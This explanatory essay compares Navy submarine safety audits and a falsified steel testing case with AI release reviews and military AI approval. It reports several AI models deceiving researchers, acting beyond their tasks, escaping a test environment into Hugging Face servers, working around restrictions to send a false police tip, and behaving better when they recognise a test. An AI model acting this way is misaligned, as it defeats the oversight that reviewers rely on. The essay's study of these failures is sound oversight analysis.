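In 1984 the Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole programme. The following year it set up the independent safety and quality assurance office, whose auditors soon found discrepancies in certified systems. Several components had also broken down. Senior engineers then reviewed the programme, and their work became more urgent after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986. The engineers found what Sullivan called "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements.

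Until then, auditors had examined only individual submarines, and people assumed that a second audit of the same submarine would find nothing. The Navy decided that these audits were not rigorous or complete enough, and in 1986 it began auditing facilities and headquarters every two years as well. It also concluded that the auditors needed equal standing with the programme managers and the technical authority.

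The Navy lost no submarines while standards were slipping, so judging SUBSAFE by losses alone would have given it no reason to act. Similarly, the Nimrod's long service convinced people that the aircraft was safe. The SUBSAFE auditors found the decline because they examined the work itself. The safety office dates only from 1985, so it can't explain why no certified submarine was lost in SUBSAFE's first 22 years.

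Independent offices also need enough experts to do the work. The Navy's ship engineering headquarters hired over 1,000 engineers from 1998 onward, but so many others left that it gained only 300. Sullivan told Congress that he remained concerned about the headquarters' ability to support and oversee submarine construction and maintenance.

### The falsified steel tests

The strongest evidence against SUBSAFE comes from a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, owned by Bradken, the Navy's leading supplier of steel castings for submarine hulls. Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, falsified test results for 32 years to hide that steel had failed the Navy's strength and toughness tests. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), she did this for more than 240 batches, about half the castings the foundry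 produced for the Navy. The fraud affected 30 submarines.

The foundry tested its own steel and certified the results. According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, it supplied parts directly or indirectly to two shipbuilders, Electric Boat and Huntington Ingalls, which delivered them to the Navy. Bradken billed the shipbuilders for the steel as though it met the specification, and they billed the Navy, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. Pays $10.8 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

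A shipyard inspector, a Navy supervisor and a headquarters auditor could each have checked the certificate carefully and found that its numbers met the standard. None of them would have caught the fault, because all three checks relied on the same false number.

According to the Department of Energy's *Falsified Test Results for Components that have Potential Safety Implications* (2022), the falsified tests included the Charpy test, which measures toughness by breaking a notched sample. Inspectors don't break pieces off finished parts, so routine inspections of the castings would probably have missed the problem too.

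SUBSAFE requires verifiable evidence, but that doesn't mean anyone has verified it. The Maritime Executive's *Metallurgist Pleads Guilty to Faking Tests on U.S. Nuclear-Sub Steel* (2021) reports that the laboratory kept two sets of books, one with the real results and one with the results it gave customers. About half the batches were falsified, so an auditor who compared five random certificates with the real results would have had a 97 percent chance of finding at least one fake, but the auditor would have needed to know about the second set of books. It would have been safer to have another laboratory test spare metal from a few batches.

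The fraud came to light in May 2017 because Thomas was about to retire. Johnson (2020), in *US*, an Associated Press report on the criminal complaint, says a metallurgist training to replace her noticed suspicious results. The successor had the expertise to question the numbers and access to the original test cards, which somebody had altered. According to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), Bradken reported the discrepancies to the Navy but then made misleading statements suggesting they were not fraud. The company admitted that this hindered the Navy's investigation.

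Thomas told investigators that she might have changed some results because she thought it was "a stupid requirement" to test the steel at −100°F. An engineer who disagrees with a SUBSAFE standard can ask the technical authority for a waiver, and the authority must then assess the risk. By changing the numbers, Thomas in effect granted the waivers herself, and nobody at the Navy knew there was a risk to assess.

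The court documents do not allege that any submarine part failed. TWZ's *Metallurgist Admits To Falsifying Navy Submarine Steel Strength Test Results* quotes the metallurgist's lawyer as saying that government testing did not suggest any submarine's structure was compromised. The Navy said it believed it had dealt with any risk to submarines in service. By February 2022 it had spent nearly $14 million on the problem, including 50,000 hours of engineering work, more than the $10.9 million Bradken paid to settle the case. The fraud does not prove that the submarines were unsafe, but the Navy certified submarines partly on false evidence for three decades, and the problem did not show up in its record of losses.

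Bradken agreed to create positions to oversee laboratory testing and to install a records system with protections against fraud. These measures improve the supplier's own checks, but a customer who wants independent evidence still has to test the metal or pay someone else to test it. Other navies' suppliers also provide much of the evidence themselves. ASC (2025), which maintains Australia's submarines, prefers chemical tests from an accredited laboratory but accepts an inspection certificate from metal manufacturers that lack the accreditation.

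The Navy would also have found it hard to drop the foundry. The Department of Energy described Bradken as one of very few American companies certified to supply cast materials to the nuclear industry. Both shipbuilders were still using steel from Tacoma when Thomas pleaded guilty in November 2021.

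## Release reviews at AI companies

AI companies test their own products, as the foundry in Tacoma did. Armed forces largely use models built by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company's decision to release a model is often the first of two approvals. The military reviewer who gives the second approval starts from the company's test results. If the company's reviewers could not refuse, or never saw the important evidence, the second approval is weaker too.

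### Who decides

Both companies review models under rules they wrote themselves. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test whether a model has reached "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, or "Critical" capability, which could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, judges whether the safeguards are adequate. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

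In May 2026, OpenAI added a second safety framework to show how it complies with Californian and European law, while keeping the older one as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test, the company said it was preparing a new version of its safety rules. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

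Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's procedure. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which is in effect a safety case for the company's models. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then receive the draft and the criticism and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

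| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Mainly its own staff | Mainly its own staff |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers, usually some outsiders |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Board's role | Can reverse the decision | Hears afterwards, but must approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' models posing similar risks |
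| What the public sees | Summaries of test results | Summaries of test results, a redacted Risk Report and sometimes an outside review |

In the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, the technical authority and the safety office can each stop a submarine's certification, but OpenAI's advisory group has no such power over releases. Anthropic's scaling officer comes closer, because the officer is one of two people who approve releases, but the policy has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

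Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model. It promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a smaller update, customers get a summary of test results and have to trust the company's judgement that the update is small.

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic no longer promises to pause even if competitors do not, because it thinks that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace. The company approved and published each change, so this is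 not drift, but a military office that cites the policy in its own approval needs to record which version it means.

### What staff and outsiders can check

At least 200 Anthropic employees see the complete Risk Report. All staff with regular clearance saw it until July 2026, but the company now restricts some highly sensitive material. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. An employee who thinks the company followed every step and still reached the wrong answer can't use this channel and has to give internal feedback, which reaches the board and the trust only after the executives have decided. About once a year an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but "not substantive outcomes". Haddon-Cave criticised this kind of audit after the Nimrod accident.

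Anthropic has stricter rules for outsiders who review a Risk Report itself. They may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income, and the trust must approve the choice. Formally, they are much more independent than QinetiQ was. But they receive the report after the executives have approved it, up to a week after the board and the trust do, and then have 30 days to comment. For now, outside reviewers can embarrass the company but can't delay a release, though Anthropic says it will try to have their reviews finished before the board and the trust see a report.

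METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one section of Anthropic's August risk report, with access to a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

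Readers have little means of checking either conclusion. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that redactions had taken place, so it did not have to present the public evidence as sufficient. A military reviewer who reads only the published version gets the conclusion without most of the reasons for it, as the second nurse does in a primed check.

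Anthropic must obtain an outside review when it concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and its report on that model is heavily redacted. On 9 November the company published test results for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said that the model had probably not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. Together they leave it unclear whether the review requirement applies yet.

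### Early strains in 2022 and 2024

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint review body, the Deployment Safety Board, before either of the present frameworks existed. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the safety board's approval. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, relying on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied, then confirmed, that the trial had used an OpenAI model. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the trial when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it.

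The safety board could not refuse a trial it did not know about, even if it had all the powers it needed. Nobody knows whether it would have refused if asked. Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it learned of the trial, which suggests that asking it first might have changed little.

OpenAI's safety reviewers knew about the May 2024 release of GPT-4o but had very little time to review it. The Washington Post reported that safety staff had to fit their testing into one week to meet the launch date, and one employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

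Both accounts may be accurate. A team can run every test on a list in a week and still have no time to investigate an odd result, retrain the model and test it again. Because the date was fixed, a bad result would also have forced somebody to cancel a public event. The Navy's captains in Japan had faced similar pressure to sail. But there is no evidence that a longer review would have found a fault serious enough to stop the release of GPT-4o.

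### A refusal

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short in alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what its developers and users intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it.

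This review was not a rubber stamp. The company gave up a major product a few weeks before the planned launch because of the model's behaviour in tests, when no customer had been harmed. None of the earlier military cases includes a refusal that gave up as much and was as public.

The decision may have cost OpenAI less than it appears, however, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. It is unclear who made the decision, and whether the executives would have followed the safety staff's advice if it had concerned the company's only new model. Deceiving testers and leaving an assigned task are conspicuous faults, so catching them is little evidence of how often reviewers catch subtler ones. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195* that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.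 An outsider would need both models' results on the same tests to judge whether the successor was safer or the bar for release was lower.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause on general release does not necessarily stop a company from using a model itself or supplying it to selected customers, which could include armed forces.

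### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also need to be able to tell others what they find. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October the press was reporting that they might have shared sensitive material with an outside safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). Both sides gave public accounts a week later, which Chan reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

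OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain what they had shared or with whom.

The researchers said the company had put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought METR in after a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also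 wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

In both accounts, the dispute is about how the researchers handled information. The accounts differ on whether the three had permission, and settling that would require the messages and the policy that applied to them. A company can reasonably punish leaks and still welcome outside evaluation. But an evaluator such as METR depends on insiders to explain the evidence and point out what is missing. If those insiders can't tell which conversations might get them fired, the careful ones will say less, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. The researchers' fear is plausible, but their letter doesn't show how many colleagues have become quieter.

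### Two months to notice a false police report

On the day OpenAI defended the dismissals, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

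In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". It is not clear how much of the delay was spent detecting the tip and how much was spent deciding what to do.

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, so the model had passed its release review about nine months before it sent the tip. The company's staff controlled the tests and could have examined what the model did, but for some time nobody noticed. A reviewer gains little from access to evidence that nobody examines before the next decision. In September 2026 OpenAI released new models within weeks of each other. At that pace, if a fault takes two months to surface, the company will often have approved its next model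 by then.

Anthropic published the cases itself, including embarrassing ones, and stopped the activity that had caused them. It behaved better than BAE did at the Nimrod handover meetings. But a company can disclose only the incidents it has found, and no one knows how many Anthropic missed.

### AI systems as reviewers

Companies produce far more test records than people can read, so they have begun to use AI for some of the reviewing. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic warns in its policy that future systems might be able to manipulate the evidence used to judge them.

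Even cooperative AI agents can fail as a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five Anthropic models and typically about 30 runs per arrangement. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

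Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so a program that stayed within it would miss at least half of the cases. The researchers wanted to see whether the agents would exceed the budget or miss cases. In each team, a manager gave eight programmers different parts of the work, and the programmers could not talk to one another.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs written by a single agent, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 5 points and 1 point for the remaining two.

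Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, which resembles social loafing in people. The agents did their own parts, but the teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When an agent did notice the problem, it more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent.

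The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average gain over the basic team across all five models, and how much of that gain remained after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | More cases caught (percentage points) | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no team | 24.1 | 3.9 |
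| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. Most of the lead's benefit disappears in the last column, which suggests that it came from more testing and fixing. The safety document, in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work, hardly affected testing or fixing but seems to have made each programmer more cautious. Teams reliably reached the level of a single agent only when they had both the lead and the document.

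The researchers tried three kinds of review: a dedicated reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager. They tested each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, and none of the six versions reliably closed the gap. One possible reason is that a reviewer could only send back one part, while the lead could repair the whole program. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not work either.

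The explanation is less certain than the gap. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour already knowing how many patients each program had missed, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The teams also did worse, by 3 to 17 points, in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised one model's teams above the single agent on an ethics score, which also came from a Claude model.

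These agents were building software, not deciding whether to release a model, and the researchers tested only one company's models. A safety lead is also a poor second approver because it repairs the work it is judging. Since every agent in a team ran on the same model, they would all share any blind spot in that model, and changing the lead would not remove it.

Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. A company that has tested a model alone, or in a team on one task, therefore can't predict how safely a team of copies will do a different job. Armed forces that plan to use such teams would have to test each one on its intended job.

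## Keeping two approvals independent in a military model release

After a company releases a model, a military office still has to decide whether to use it and for what. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, put a deadline on that second decision by ordering that the latest AI models be in use there within 30 days of their public release. The order is part of an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

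### The deadline and the waiver board

Hegseth made the deadline a primary criterion for buying models. He argued that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His strategy lists testing, certification and authorisations to operate among the "blockers" that staff must eliminate. An authorisation to operate is a senior official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a military network. Hegseth also asked for rapid reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's authorisation without repeating the review. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but the second office's approval then depends entirely on the first's.

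The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says barriers such as testing "are now treated as operational risks". The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board and receives monthly progress reports on the department's main AI projects. The Under Secretary's office also published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises programmes on testing AI during development. One official is therefore responsible for testing advice, progress and waivers, responsibilities that the Navy's SUBSAFE programme deliberately kept apart.

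A separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sets the rules for testing systems under realistic conditions. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets out its general policy, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Both are the Department of Defense's own rules, so the board can probably waive them except where they repeat a statute. Hegseth also told the department's chief AI office to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with his strategy. It is unclear how much weight the 2024 rules still carry when they conflict with the deadline.

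The strategy doesn't abolish the second approval, and 30 days is enough for a serious review of many updates. The incentives are more worrying, because the chief AI office has to report every month on how fast projects deploy, and it ranks a wider set of projects by speed and impact. Nothing in the strategy requires anyone to count faulty releases or the faults that reviewers catch, so a missed fault may not show up in the monthly figures the way a 40-day review will.

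### Government access before release

The government may also see a model before the public does. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

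Adam Conner leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government has in effect begun licensing models. He points out that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the administration let it release the model broadly. Conner's fears about political abuse are speculative, but the sequence supports his main point, because a company that had seen the first case would be reluctant to refuse a request.

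The government can therefore stop a release, which many reviewers in earlier cases could not do in practice. But its benchmark measures how dangerous a model could be if a hacker used it. A model could pass and still be bad at planning an operation, so a military reviewer shouldn't treat access under the order as a check on fitness for use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the voluntary system could leave gaps if developers don't take part or the review is too short. It also describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June, which requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", though these requirements still have to be turned into tests.

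Much of this process is secret. The administration finished the framework by early August but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who can read it or whether it restricts sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could prevent allies from running their own tests on an American model before its release.

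Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to see the framework. The government replied on 30 October that it would release none of the 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The January strategy also has a classified annex and does not require the Barrier Removal Board to publish its waivers.

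### An invented example

Suppose a headquarters uses an AI model to plan the trucks, roads and fuel for supply convoys, including how many trucks to send. A contractor retrains the model every month on recent convoy records. Two people must approve each update, and planners keep using the previous version until both have signed. The contractor's test lead runs 400 past planning problems. The government reviewer heads an office of four qualified testers, who run 150 problems that the contractor has never seen. The office's tests take 32 tester-days per update, so the four testers finish in eight working days.

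The arrangement starts in January and works well. In October the contractor delivers an update retrained on records from a warm summer, and the model now plans 15 percent too little fuel for convoys in freezing weather. The test lead's test problems come from the same records, so the update passes them. The government office's problems include winter convoys from another command, and in January its testers would have found the shortfall within a day, but the office has changed since then.

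### Reading results instead of producing them

For the first three months, both sets of tests gave the same results. The second set began to seem wasteful to the office, so it started reading the contractor's report instead. This turned its review into a primed check, shaped by the contractor's findings. Both approvals now depend on the summer records, and reading the report more carefully would not reveal that winter records are missing.

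To keep its evidence separate, the office has to test the model on problems from other sources and record its verdict before anyone opens the contractor's report. The best arguments for this are the Navy's falsified steel tests, which nobody could detect from the foundry's certificate, and the Barksdale crew's discovery of the warheads.

Separate evidence takes a lot of staff time and equipment. Test problems become outdated as roads and vehicles change, and the contractor may eventually train the model on them by accident. If the office replaces 30 problems a month and each takes half a day to write and check, that uses 15 of its 32 tester-days. The office also needs its own secure computers and a copy of the model.

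*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety company Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposes that outside evaluators start earlier and work inside the developer with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this, since it hopes to do such work, but the example is a good one. Evaluators who work beside the developer's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, so somebody outside should still test the final version.

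### Empty posts

By August, two of the four testers have left and a third is on loan to another project. One tester would need 32 working days to do the full review, but a new update arrives about every 21 working days. The remaining tester completes only the part of the review that fits in that time, and the reviewer still signs the same form.

The headquarters could stop releases automatically whenever it has fewer than three qualified testers. Three testers can finish in 11 working days, but two would need 16, which leaves too little time to send back a faulty update and test the corrected one. The Seventh Fleet had no such minimum for training, because a mitigation plan could replace a certificate. The rule has to count only people who can do the job, or apprentices will fill the roster, as they did in the nuclear force.

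If a release requires a minimum number of qualified reviewers, one resignation can leave planners with an old model for months, including any faults the next update would have fixed. Commanders will be tempted to declare a trainee qualified. But the people who can fill the vacancy will at least notice a stopped release, which they would not do if releases continued with a thinner review.

### Waivers that become permanent

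After several good updates, the programme manager gets a standing waiver for "minor" updates, defined as those that change the contractor's overall test score by less than one point from the previous month. The October update qualifies easily because the contractor's tests include almost no freezing weather. The rule also permits slow decline, since a model that loses 0.9 points a month will be nine points worse after ten months without needing a full review.

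A better waiver would cover one requirement and one version of the model, and expire after 30 days. Reviewers would compare each update with the last fully reviewed version, so that the record shows the total of any small losses since then. Someone other than the programme manager should grant the waiver, as in SUBSAFE, where the technical authority decides.

The waiver's expiry date must have an effect, unlike the new training dates in the Seventh Fleet's plans. An expiry date is easier to enforce in software, because the headquarters can have the system return to the previous version when the waiver lapses. However, this may happen in the middle of an operation, so staff must keep the older version ready and remember how it behaves differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends similar controls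 for advanced models generally, with repeated authorisation and monitoring during use as well as tests before release.

### Pressure to sign

Each month the headquarters circulates a chart showing how long each update waited and which office delayed it. In October the last tester tries a few of the old winter problems and gets odd fuel figures. Investigating them would take a week. The reviewer reports to the programme manager, who writes the reviewer's annual appraisal and has promised the update by Friday. The reviewer decides the figures are within tolerance and signs.

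Moving the reviewer to a different chain of command would remove the most direct pressure to approve. SUBSAFE is a better model than Britain's release to service, because SUBSAFE reviewers can stop a certification, while the service chiefs still control release to service. Some shared superior is unavoidable, since even separate services answer to one minister. That superior should be senior enough that overruling the reviewer requires a deliberate decision attributable to a named person.

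An outside reviewer doesn't suffer when convoys run on an outdated plan, and so may hold up an update over something trivial. Disputes also take longer to settle when they go up two chains of command. The headquarters can limit both problems by giving the senior official two days to decide, and by adding counts of faults caught before release and faults discovered afterward to the chart of delays.

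None of this helps the tester who saw the odd fuel figures but whose boss dismissed them. The maintenance bay chief at Minot likewise had a correct warning but no way to stop the move herself. A protected route would let the tester send a written objection to an official outside both approving offices. The release would wait until that official answered the objection with evidence.

Some objections will be mistaken, and some will come from people with a grudge. If one update in ten draws an objection and each objection takes two days to resolve, the average delay per update is only a fifth of a day, although a two-day delay could come at a bad moment. The rules also have to state in advance who may receive classified or commercially sensitive details, to avoid a dispute like the one over the researchers OpenAI dismissed.

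### Measuring whether reviewers look

The headquarters wants to find out that its reviewer is failing before a convoy runs out of fuel, but it can learn very little from the record of approvals. Suppose that 5 percent of the updates reaching a good reviewer are faulty, and that the reviewer catches 80 percent of those and rejects no sound ones. Each update then has a 4 percent chance of being rejected (0.05 × 0.8), and the chance of no rejections in 20 updates is 44 percent (0.96 to the power of 20). At one update a month, it would take 74 updates, or more than six years, for the chance of no rejections to fall below 5 percent.

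An official outside both offices could get an answer sooner by restoring a known old fault to a copy of the model and submitting it as an ordinary update. The installation system would accept only the genuine version's digital signature, so the faulty copy could never reach the planners. The official would also need to track how often the reviewer rejects sound updates, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted fault.

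Even 20 planted faults give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer catches 16, the estimate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 94 percent. A reviewer whose true rate was 60 percent would catch at least 16 about one time in 20. With 80 caught out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71 to 87 percent, but planting 100 faults at two a month would take more than four years. Planting them all in one week would be quicker, but the reviewer would know it was a test and might prepare for it, as Minot's "A Team" did for inspectors.

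The overall catch rate can also hide a lack of independence. The table gives invented results for the test lead and the reviewer, who each examined the same 20 seeded faults and recorded their findings before talking to each other.

| | Reviewer caught | Reviewer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test lead caught | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Test lead missed | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The reviewer caught 80 percent of all the faults but only two of the five that the test lead had missed. Those five matter most, because the test lead would have stopped the others anyway. If the two checks were independent, both people would have missed about one of the 20 faults (a quarter times a fifth), but they both missed three. Five faults are too few for a firm conclusion, since catching two of five is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 5 to 85 percent. The official should therefore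 plant more faults that the contractor's tests are likely to miss, such as errors that occur in weather or terrain seldom included in the contractor's records.

In the meantime, computer logs can help by recording which results the reviewer opened, for how long, and whether the office ran its own tests. A reviewer who approves a 200-page report four minutes after it arrives has not read it. A long session doesn't prove that the reviewer read the report, though, because the file may simply have been left open.

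### Tests that a model recognises

Two reviewers can both wrongly approve a model that behaves differently during tests, even if they have separate staff, test problems and chains of command. Inspecting a weld does not change its strength, but a model responds to its input, and test problems often look artificial. If the model can recognise both reviewers' tests, making the reviewers more independent of each other will not remove this shared source of error.

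This has become a practical concern with the latest commercial models, which the Pentagon wants to field quickly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The figure doesn't show how much, if at all, this changed the model's behaviour.

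Anthropic's own audit of the same model, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, comes closer to that question. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and an AI judge then scored each transcript. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

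A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57 percent against 53). The author did the work in a couple of days, calls it tentative and tried this line in only one environment. OpenAI had also reported in March that awareness of being evaluated influenced the results of some alignment tests.

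The convoy model could have a similar fault. It should look up every bridge's current weight limit, but it sometimes reuses an old figure to save steps. Suppose it does this in 34 percent of real plans and 7 percent of recognisable tests. A reviewer who watched 20 real plans would almost certainly see the shortcut, since the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 4,000. In 20 recognisable tests, the chance of seeing none is 23 percent, and the reviewer would expect only one or two cases, which would look like stray errors. If the contractor's test lead ran another 20 recognisable tests, the two people would have a more precise estimate of the 7 percent rate but still wouldn't know how often the model takes the shortcut in real plans.

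The reviewer can check for this by running the same problems with and without a line that identifies them as a test. A large difference in the results is a warning, but finding no difference is less reassuring, because the model may recognise the test even without the line. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined both whether models tend to distinguish tests from real use and whether they are able to. A military reviewer needs to know both, because a model that rarely mentions being tested may still be able to tell.

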